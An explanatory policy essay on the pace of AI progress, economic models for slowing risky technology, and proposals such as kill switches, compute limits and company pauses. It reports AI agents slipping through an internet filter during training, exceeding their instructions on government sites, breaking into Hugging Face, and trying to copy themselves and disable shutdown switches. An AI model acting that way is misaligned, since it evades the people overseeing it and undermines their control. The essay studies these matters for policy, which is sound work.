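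AI use at work is still limited. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reported Census Bureau figures that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

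National statistics do not show a productivity boom either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That was at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

Small effects like these are to be expected when few people use AI heavily. If the 16% who use it daily each saved a tenth of their working time, the total saving would be 1.6% of working hours. Spread over three years, that is about half a percent a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity. Even this assumes that employers put the saved time to good use.

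Unreliability also limits AI's economic effect. METR's 50% horizon is the length of task that a model fails half the time, and few employers would hand over work at that failure rate. The horizon for 80% success is four to ten times shorter. For the early version of Mythos Preview, it was about three hours instead of 17, and one attempt in five would still fail. Companies also need time to reorganise, as Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. Capability can therefore grow rapidly for years while the economic effects stay modest.

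If sales kept growing eightfold each year, AI would soon be a large enough part of the economy to be clearly visible in economic statistics. AI companies can also use their newest models in their own research without waiting for other businesses to adopt them, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to slow progress in capabilities, except by limiting the companies' income.

### Forecasts revised in both directions

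Bengio and colleagues considered three possibilities for the years to 2030. Progress could slow or stop, for example because developers run short of data or energy. It could continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI sped up AI research. Progress has not slowed in 2026, but it still could, since a shortage might affect only the much larger training runs that companies plan for later in the decade.

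The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its forecasts more than once. Its scenario *AI 2027* described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to 75%. Around the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was late 2029, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it.

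By April the forecasts were moving the other way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's date forward to mid-2028, mainly because METR's time horizon was doubling faster than the forecasters had assumed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August.

The largest revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the report that AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times. Three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was below 4% even under their most aggressive model. They all now expect that during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company could replace all its human researchers with AI and be better off. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all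 white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

These dates deserve less confidence than the size of the revision suggests. The METR estimate that influenced them most has a wide range and is based largely on evidence that the public cannot see. The group's model also gave so little probability to what the group now believes has happened that the group should doubt what the model predicts next. But other forecasters have mostly erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, while leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

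Paul Christiano, who in 2018 expected a slow takeoff, has grown more alarmed too. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, said AI might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause.

### What would change the picture

AI capability averaged over many tasks has grown gradually in the strict sense, though not slowly. In mathematics and some kinds of hacking, however, it has changed abruptly. Several models in a row far above METR's trend would be good evidence of a general jump. If the trend's doubling time lengthened to a year or more, and other tests showed a similar slowdown, progress would have become slow as well as gradual.

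AI companies have automated a large share of their research within months, but the pace of progress has probably risen by less. The most useful new evidence would be independent tests of models from several companies. If these tests showed that the pace had doubled, as METR estimated at Anthropic, and the pace kept rising, gradual progress would be a poor assumption for policy. If AI came to do most research tasks while the trend in capability stayed the same, bottlenecks would be the more likely explanation.

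The evidence that AI has progressed slowly is strongest for its spread into businesses. That evidence would weaken if the share of companies reporting that AI affected their profit rose well above 37%, and if productivity growth stayed above its recent range for several quarters.

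## What is learned by going slowly

Even with good forecasts of AI capability, people would still be unsure how much harm AI will do. Economists have studied whether to use a new technology now or wait, when it may be impossible to withdraw later. Waiting then has option value, which is the value of keeping the choice open until more is known. This can justify restraint even if progress is gradual and the technology will probably turn out well.

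### A choice nobody can reverse

Suppose a technology is good with probability 0.8, in which case it is worth 10 a year for ten years. Otherwise it is bad, and using it causes an irreversible loss of 300. Full use from the start is worth 20 on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300), so a government that had to make a final decision at the start would go ahead.

If the government waits a year, at most nine good years remain, but it has a chance q of learning whether the technology is good. If it finds out, it uses the technology only if it is good, which is worth 72 on average (0.8 × 90). If it doesn't find out, it goes ahead anyway, which is worth only 12 (72 − 60). Waiting is therefore worth 12 + 60q, which is more than the 20 from going ahead immediately if q exceeds about 13%. With q at 20%, waiting is worth 24.

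A year's delay can be worthwhile even if it will probably yield no answer, because it gives up 8 on average and an answer would save 60. If the delay is certain to yield no answer, it is a loss.

Option value also counts against permanent bans. If the technology had only a 70% chance of being good, using it immediately would lose 20 on average, and never using it would be worth zero. Waiting a year with q at 20% would be worth 12.6 (0.2 × 0.7 × 90), because the government could still start if the news was good. The October 2025 call to ban superintelligence keeps this option open because the proposed ban is conditional.

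### Adopting one industry at a time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. In their model, the technology spreads gradually but improves at a steady rate whether or not anyone uses it.

The technology may bring a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some industries can go back to the old technology, but others cannot. For example, schools that rely on language models might be unable to give them up even after learning that the models harm pupils.

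In this model, people learn simply by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, so each year without one makes people more confident that there will be none. An industry should switch to the technology once its immediate gain from doing so exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. The industries where the technology would do the least harm switch first.

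Acemoglu and Lensman work through two cases that start with a 20% chance of disaster. Damages would be between one and five times an industry's output, and half the industries using the technology could not go back. In one case the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and in the other 1.8 points faster. Their formula gives these results:

| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of disaster | Industries using it (0.6 points faster) | Industries using it (1.8 points faster) |
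|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

After the first couple of decades, the technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful. A short delay also gives up little, since most of the faster-improving technology's benefits lie in the future. In the earlier example, if the good technology were worth only 2 in its first year but still 100 in total, waiting would be worthwhile with q as low as 3%.

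This result holds only if the damages are larger than the benefits. When the possible harm is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Companies left to themselves adopt AI too quickly, because other people bear part of the harm. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across industries. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax on AI would slow adoption in every industry but could not correct the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider keeping AI out of the most dangerous industries until a set date and letting the others choose freely whether to adopt it. Both policies limit the use of AI rather than its development.

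The timescales of 40 to 60 years are illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman's model stops working if the technology improves by more than 4% a year, the rate at which they discount future benefits. Anyone who expects automated AI research to transform the economy expects much faster improvement.

A more important assumption is that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity, and they argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is plausible for phishing, but hospitals could hardly have learned that Epic's tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases if nobody had tried it on patients.

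### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both learning by doing and learning by waiting. People learn by doing when they develop or deploy a technology on a larger scale and see what happens, which can make harm irreversible. They learn by waiting when information arrives with time, as when a side effect takes years to appear, but waiting postpones the benefits.

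The earlier example shows how much depends on the kind of harm. Suppose the government runs a trial at a tenth of full scale for the first year, instead of waiting or going ahead fully. The trial has a 50% chance of revealing whether the technology is bad. The government then moves to full use unless the trial shows that it is.

If the technology is good, the trial earns 1 and the next nine years earn 90, which adds 72.8 to the plan's expected value (0.8 × 91). If it is bad and first-year harm shrinks with scale, the loss is 30 when the trial exposes the problem and 300 when it does not. The average loss is 165, which subtracts 33 (0.2 × 165), so the plan is worth 39.8. But if any use causes the whole loss, the trial exposes the problem too late, and the plan is worth only 12.8 (72.8 − 0.2 × 300).

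| What happens in the first year | Average value |
|---|---|
| Full use | 20 |
| No use, with a 20% chance of learning the truth | 24 |
| Small trial, harm shrinks with scale | 39.8 |
| Small trial, any use causes the whole loss | 12.8 |

A trial that reveals nothing is also worth 12.8, even if it does little harm, because full use follows and causes the whole loss. Gradual use can therefore replace restraint only when early harm is both small and informative.

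Hiring software usually meets both conditions. An employer can try it on a few vacancies, check whom it rejects, and compensate anyone it treated unfairly. The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 were also small enough to contain, and developers learned from them. An engineered pathogen fails the first condition, since a single release might spread around the world. An AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control fails the second condition.

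For that last danger, restraint has option value only if people can learn about the system without giving it power. Theory or experiments on weaker models might help, though Irving fears that the decisive evidence will come too late.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

A company may take more risk than society would like, because it gains more from success or bears less of the harm. The company may also know more about its technology than the regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit for this situation. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would take the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. It raises the cap when the evidence is reassuring and leaves it unchanged when the evidence is bad.

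Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the cap, whatever the company knows and however much risk it likes. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than make the decision itself, and the cap has the same effect. If the company knows more and stops short of the cap, it has found bad news or is waiting for news. Because the company is at least as willing to take risks as society is, any reason strong enough to hold it back is also a good reason for society to hold back.

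The paper's second theorem shows that, among the rules that give this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. A regulator that instead paid the company to go all the way up to the cap would later want to withdraw the payment, because an unpaid company might stop early if it discovered a danger. The proof assumes that the technology can be at only a finite number of levels.

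The cap does not slow a company that is already below the limit, so people can agree on a cap without agreeing on how fast AI will improve. If capability grows slowly, the only burden is measurement and inspection, but the cap may hold companies back if capability grows as fast as it has in 2026.

The theorems do not give a number for the cap. Setting one would require a measure of how far a technology has advanced, and AI capability has no agreed unit. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it. They write that the 2023 call for a pause seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. Their paper is dated June 2026, the month before two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which is the kind of evidence an adaptive limit is supposed to respond to.

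Koh and Sanguanmoo treat learning as the main benefit of going slowly, but people can also use the time to reduce the danger. They show that the same kind of rule remains best if people can make a harmful technology safe over time, for instance through better laws or safety research.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Nobody can learn from a trial that ends in extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for economic growth. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the tradeoff.

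The best length of time to run this AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, people should run it for 40 years. Survivors would be 55 times as rich, but the chance of extinction would be about one in three. If the benefit shrinks faster, at a rate many economists consider more realistic (a "risk aversion" of 2 instead of 1), people should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the risk were 2% a year, they should not run the AI at all in either case.

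Under the second assumption, Jones calculates that people should accept at most a 7% risk of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. On a scale where death counts as zero, such wealth would make life only a sixth better than the average American's life today, and ordinary growth would bring part of that improvement anyway. If AI also halved the yearly death rate, people should accept a risk of up to 30%, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra money does. Bostrom's timing model also depends heavily on such gains in life expectancy.

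Jones acknowledges that he leaves out spending on safety and the possibility of waiting until the risk is lower. Nobody learns anything in his model, so waiting has no option value. His limits on acceptable risk make most sense once further delay would no longer reduce the risk, and would be too high before then.

### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question whether people must choose between growth and survival. They distinguish state risk, the danger of living with a given level of technology, from transition risk, the danger of moving to the next level. Nuclear weapons create a state risk because every year brings another chance of war, while an experiment with a dangerous virus creates a transition risk.

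If all the danger is state risk, stopping progress eventually makes catastrophe inevitable. A constant risk of 0.1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving for 5,000. People can survive in the long run only by reaching a safer state. The same is true in the case Cotton-Barratt considered, where it is best to hurry through the dangerous stage.

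Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an economic reason to expect a safer future. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they are willing to give up more for safety. Risk therefore rises at first, as dangerous technologies arrive, and falls later, as people spend more to control them. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", similar to a curve economists have proposed for pollution.

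In one simulation, the risk today is about 0.1% a year and the long-run chance of survival is about 65%. If all technology jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip a decade of risk.

The effect of pace on transition risk depends on how much the yearly risk rises when progress speeds up. If progress goes twice as fast, each stretch of it takes half as long, so the total risk of that stretch halves if the yearly risk stays the same. The total risk is unchanged if the yearly risk doubles, and it doubles if the yearly risk quadruples, perhaps because rushed developers skip tests. Jones's model is the middle case, so changing the pace doesn't affect the total risk, although stopping does.

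The argument for speed applies to faster progress in everything, including protective technologies and the wealth to pay for them, so it does not show that speeding up AI alone would be safer. It also assumes that governments respond well to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve at the same rate however fast technology advances. Faster technological progress then makes an avoidable catastrophe certain. Carlsmith similarly worries that safety work will fall behind capability.

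A later version of the paper is more compatible with slowing down. In it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Stagnation is therefore usually not the safest option, but the safest rate could still be lower than the current one.

### Whether extra time produces safety

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the distinction between the two risks to a frontier AI company. He assumes that capability grows very quickly, with only 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. He takes this timing from the AI Futures Project, along with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI if development continues at full speed. Both numbers are judgements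 rather than measurements.

Slowing down means living with dangerous models for months longer, and it doesn't change the danger of each new step. A pause stops new steps, but existing models stay in use. So in Gan's model, extra time lowers the total risk only if researchers use it to make AI safer.

Gan supposes that a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay no advance by more than a year, so that a rival cannot take the lead. To keep the most capable model under the ceiling, safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. At the rate Gan assumes, this would take about 17 months even if the company used all its compute for safety. The company has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

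One way to keep both is to do safety research first and then develop the AI at the original pace. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late has four times as much. It can repeat the original development with an eighth of its compute instead of half and use the rest for safety, so the added chips would not produce the jump in capability that Belrose feared. The regulator would have to prevent the company from using the extra chips to go faster.

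If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the risk falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including everything in the first two years. Few companies could survive two years without revenue. At the rate of safety research Gan assumes, customers lose about 4% under a plan that starts with seven and a half months of safety work. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and a regulator would have to choose the rule before finding out.

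### Rivals and hidden evidence

These models' most serious omission is a rival that reacts. Acemoglu and Lensman's ideal path has a single planner, and Koh and Sanguanmoo have one company and one regulator. Gan's model includes a rival only as the reason for the deadline.

A rival can remove the benefit of waiting. In the worked example, suppose one company waits while another immediately uses the technology at full scale, and a bad technology harms everyone. The company that waits still loses 300 if the technology is bad, and gets only nine good years if it is good. Waiting is then worth 12, however much the company learns that year. If it could earn the same 10 a year by joining in, immediate use would still be worth 20. With q at 20%, waiting would be worth 24 to each company if both waited, but each does better by going ahead if it expects the other to. Gan notes that racing models treat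 the rival as a player with its own strategy. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) is a recent example of such a model.

The models also assume that evidence will be available. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator knows less than the company, but the company cannot choose what the regulator finds out. Real AI companies can, as Anthropic did when it redacted evidence from METR's assessment. To set an adaptive speed limit, a regulator would need the power to see such evidence and to apply the same limit to every competitor. It could have that power over companies in its own country, but not over those abroad.

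## National measures to slow AI or keep the power to do so

To enforce an adaptive speed limit, a regulator would have to see what AI companies are developing and be able to stop them. Some national proposals would only build that ability, while the strictest would halt frontier development now. Several of these proposals make much less sense if AI capability grows slowly. Slow diffusion matters less here because most of the measures limit development, though it affects how disruptive a limit would be.

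### Asking for the tools

Pacing the Frontier, which staff signed in July 2026, makes the mildest request. It calls on the US government to back an international effort to create "technical and governance tools" with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not specify what should trigger a slowdown or who should decide on one.

Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. An early count by company, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found 546 signatures from Anthropic, equal to 9.8% of the people who listed the company as their employer on LinkedIn. The share was 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory.

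Some signatories had strong reservations. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

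Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI as saying that he and most signatories he knew imagined a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. A limit that high would never take effect if capability grows slowly. Someone who expects slow progress could therefore support building the tools and lose little except the money spent on them.

Critics attacked the statement from both sides. Soares thought it played down the danger. He wrote that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collects complaints from the other side, most commonly that the signatories could simply stop their own work. Others suspected leading companies of wanting rules that would hold back their competitors, and Axios reports that OpenAI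 helped shape the statement's wording. This suspicion is a weak objection to the statement, which proposes no rules, but it would matter once officials started writing them.

### Preparing to regulate

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid strict rules for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to write them. Governments would require reports from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, arrange independent audits and hire people who understand the technology. They would start early because this work takes years.

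To show how light the reporting could be, Winter and Bullock cite a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. It would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. More detailed audits would be a greater burden, but Winter and Bullock think it would still be fairly small.

They accept that most of this preparation would be unnecessary if capability stopped growing and transformative AI was clearly not coming. Taxpayers would bear nearly all the loss, and nobody would have delayed a useful invention. They think a measure is worth funding even if there is a 95% chance that the money achieves nothing.

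The Institute for Progress is less sure that pacing will ever be worthwhile, but it also wants the government to prepare. It recommends 23 measures, including at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing AI models. The centre would help define in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute into safety research, defences or serving customers, though capability might still improve much faster than it does today.

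This plan also has little effect if progress is slow, since companies might never reach the thresholds. Many of the preparations, such as better cybersecurity and defences against pandemics, would be useful anyway. Others could speed AI up. IFP wants more electricity and easier construction of American data centres, because it thinks a larger lead over China would give the US more time to manage the risks.

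Officials would also need to check what companies are doing with their chips. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that barely 50 people in the world work on technology to verify this. They warn that without it, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. An inspector who cannot tell permitted computing from forbidden computing may have to demand that a company switch off all its chips.

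Existing disclosure laws leave large gaps. According to IFP, neither California's law on frontier AI nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

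Well-prepared officials could do little if restraining AI development had become technically impossible. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and is not the Matthew Barnett who argued against a long pause.

The kind of restraint he has in mind is a ban on training runs above a certain amount of compute. Governments would enforce it by moving AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor. This works as long as training a dangerous system takes tens of thousands of chips, but better methods keep reducing the compute needed for any given level of capability. Estimates of the reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even at threefold, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³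 in five years:

10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵ = 10²⁶ ÷ 243 ≈ 4 × 10²³

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training the system today would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The table shows what training it would take in five years at three rates of improvement, the lowest of which is below all the estimates.

| Fall in compute needed each year | Operations needed in five years | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
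|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,800 |
| Threefold | 4 × 10²³ | 120 |
| Tenfold | 10²¹ | 1 |

Inspectors could find a data centre with 29,000 chips from its electricity use, but 120 chips would fit in a few cabinets. A fixed legal limit would also allow more capable systems every year. At the threefold rate, in five years a company could stay just under a limit of 10²⁶ operations and still train a system that would take 2.4 × 10²⁸ operations with today's methods. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. Barnett thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would also need to cover some research on training methods.

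If training methods improve slowly, governments have more time to decide. But in the meantime, chips could spread to places where nobody tracks them, and people could come to depend on AI so much that they would oppose any limit on it. Slow adoption delays that dependence but may also make it harder to notice.

Some losses would be much harder to undo than others. Barnett thinks governments could still reduce AI companies' political influence or persuade a country to accept inspections. But governments cannot make researchers forget a better training method, and nobody knows how to prove that a company has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

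Barnett wants governments to act before they are certain, because nobody can say in advance where the point of no return is. He suggests that they require new chips to report their location and make companies disclose their capabilities and stocks of hardware. He also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they rent computing from large data centres instead. He describes the present downsides of his proposals as relatively small, but limiting purchases would give large cloud companies more power, as Narayanan and Kapoor might object. Requiring chips to report their location would do less harm to ordinary users.

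His argument also raises a problem for Winter and Bullock, who say options can be kept open with a negligible effect on innovation. If ordinary research gradually removes the option to stop, a government that wants to keep it will eventually have to limit some research.

### Companies that stop themselves

OpenAI announced its first safety pause in August 2026, after deciding that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's safety policy had committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and TechSpot reports that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, remained on hold. But OpenAI had written the policy and decided when it applied, and Axios reports that the company was also rewriting it.

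The September pause began with a failure on September 20, when an OpenAI agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The agent found a gap in the system's filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models.

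OpenAI announced the wider pause hours after disclosing a different problem. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. One had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. But OpenAI's own report attributes the pause to the gap in its internet filtering.

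The pause ended on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI moved the training of its advanced models to offline environments and strengthened its controls against unauthorised access.

OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the work was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When that proved false, the company stopped, fixed the gap and tested the system again. Finding a false assumption in a safety case is a sensible reason to stop, whether AI improves quickly or slowly.

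But OpenAI also decided for itself when the problem was solved, and it lost little ground to competitors in 11 days. The pause is weak evidence that a company would stop for months over a fault it did not know how to fix. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were said to be working on more powerful models even though they had paused some training.

An agreement between companies could last longer, because no company would fall behind by keeping it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the companies to negotiate one that outsiders could verify, because they thought AI was advancing too quickly to wait for governments. However, competitors who agree to hold back their products could break antitrust law. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, also quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests a narrow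 exemption, modelled on the Defense Production Act, that would let companies share safety practices and enforce coordinated delays.

### Powers to stop a dangerous system

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

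The Commission can use these powers when a company breaks the Act's rules, so they make sense even if AI progress is slow. The powers are better suited to controlling what companies sell in Europe than what they develop elsewhere. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may be able to do little about a model that is dangerous before its release.

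US officials had no comparable law in June, so they used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said such restrictions undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

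Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill would fine companies up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order to shut down. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with a large amount of compute. For the smallest of these, the maximum fine would be about 15 times the model's daily revenue, so ignoring an order would rarely be worthwhile.

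A kill switch imposes little burden if it is never needed, so people who expect slow progress have little reason to object. It is less clear that one would work in an emergency. Semafor points out that models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere and to disable such switches. Tom's Hardware also describes the emergency power as applying to deployed models, so it might not have covered the internal prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

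The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), lists the bill as introduced on July 23. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump has shown little interest in new limits. Condon quotes him saying in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

### Slowing every leading company

*How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes four tentative options for the US to slow all its leading AI companies at once.

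| Option | What companies would have to do | Burden if capability grows slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all their compute to serve customers | High |
| Compute shares | Use, for example, at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research | High |
| Older models | Use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research | Low |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the risk of existential catastrophe below, for example, 1% a month | Low if AI is safe |

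The federal government would impose the limits, and independent auditors with access to the companies' internal systems would check compliance. The group thinks the government could order a pause almost immediately, then replace it with a more refined rule. The group would not combine the compute shares with the rule about older models.

Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with a few exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then be making discoveries its competitors could use. The share could start at 5%, in case the rule worked badly, and rise later.

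The rule about older models has a larger effect when AI improves faster. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR has found, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks less than a fifth as long as the newest one can, so the rule would slow automated research a great deal. If the length doubled only every two years, the older model could handle tasks about three-quarters as long, and the rule would barely affect companies. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could therefore agree on the rule.

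The group thinks a risk ceiling would be best if independent assessors could estimate the danger well. But even under the ceiling in its example, three companies each running a 1% risk every month would have about a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe within 18 months (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). The group compares this with a 75% risk of an AI takeover at full speed, a figure Gan also used. It gives these figures only as illustrations and is highly uncertain about the real risk. By contrast, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion flight hours. A government could also pressure assessors to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with fixed compute shares.

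The group wants strong limits in place by the time AI fully automates coding. In August, its members' median forecasts for when this would happen ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether strong limits would already be worthwhile, but all wanted to try moderate ones immediately so that officials could gain experience.

China limits how long the US could slow AI development alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks puts the lead at only six to nine months and says "every month counts". They disagree mainly about how to use the lead. Sacks wants to keep it, while the AI Futures Project would use some of it to work on safety, then speed up again if China came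 close to overtaking. The group would prefer an international agreement, which could last much longer.

### Calling for a halt

Sanders made the strictest demand in August 2026, when he asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development immediately. In his letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full, he based the request on the companies' own promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models advanced too quickly for it to follow its safety procedures. Meta and OpenAI had promised to stop development if AI reached a "critical" level of risk that they could not control.

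Sanders believed the companies had already reached that point. His case is strongest against OpenAI, which had itself given Astra a critical rating, but OpenAI had promised to halt only until strong safeguards were in place. The letter has no legal force. Sanders warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not, but Congress would have to pass a law to make them stop.

Irving argues that a company should stop even if its competitors do not, because the situation is now so dangerous that continuing is irrational, and because each company that stops makes it easier for others to follow. His argument does not require everyone to agree first, but only people who think the danger is that great will accept it. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced in August, though he said he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

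Slow progress weakens the case for a general halt more than the case for any other measure. A halt imposes the same restriction whether the next model would be a small improvement or a huge one, and if the improvements are small, officials have more time to try something milder. Winter and Bullock thought in April that a ban on building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and they also consider it bad policy. IFP adds that a ban would prevent people from using new computing power to solve other problems.

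### What the public wants

In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast. Lieu's office supports his bill by citing an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters wanted companies to have a guaranteed way to shut down powerful AI systems.

These results suggest that politicians could support some limits without upsetting most voters. They do not show which limits people would accept. Someone who says AI is developing too fast may be worried about losing a job or about people losing control of AI, and the two worries call for different limits.

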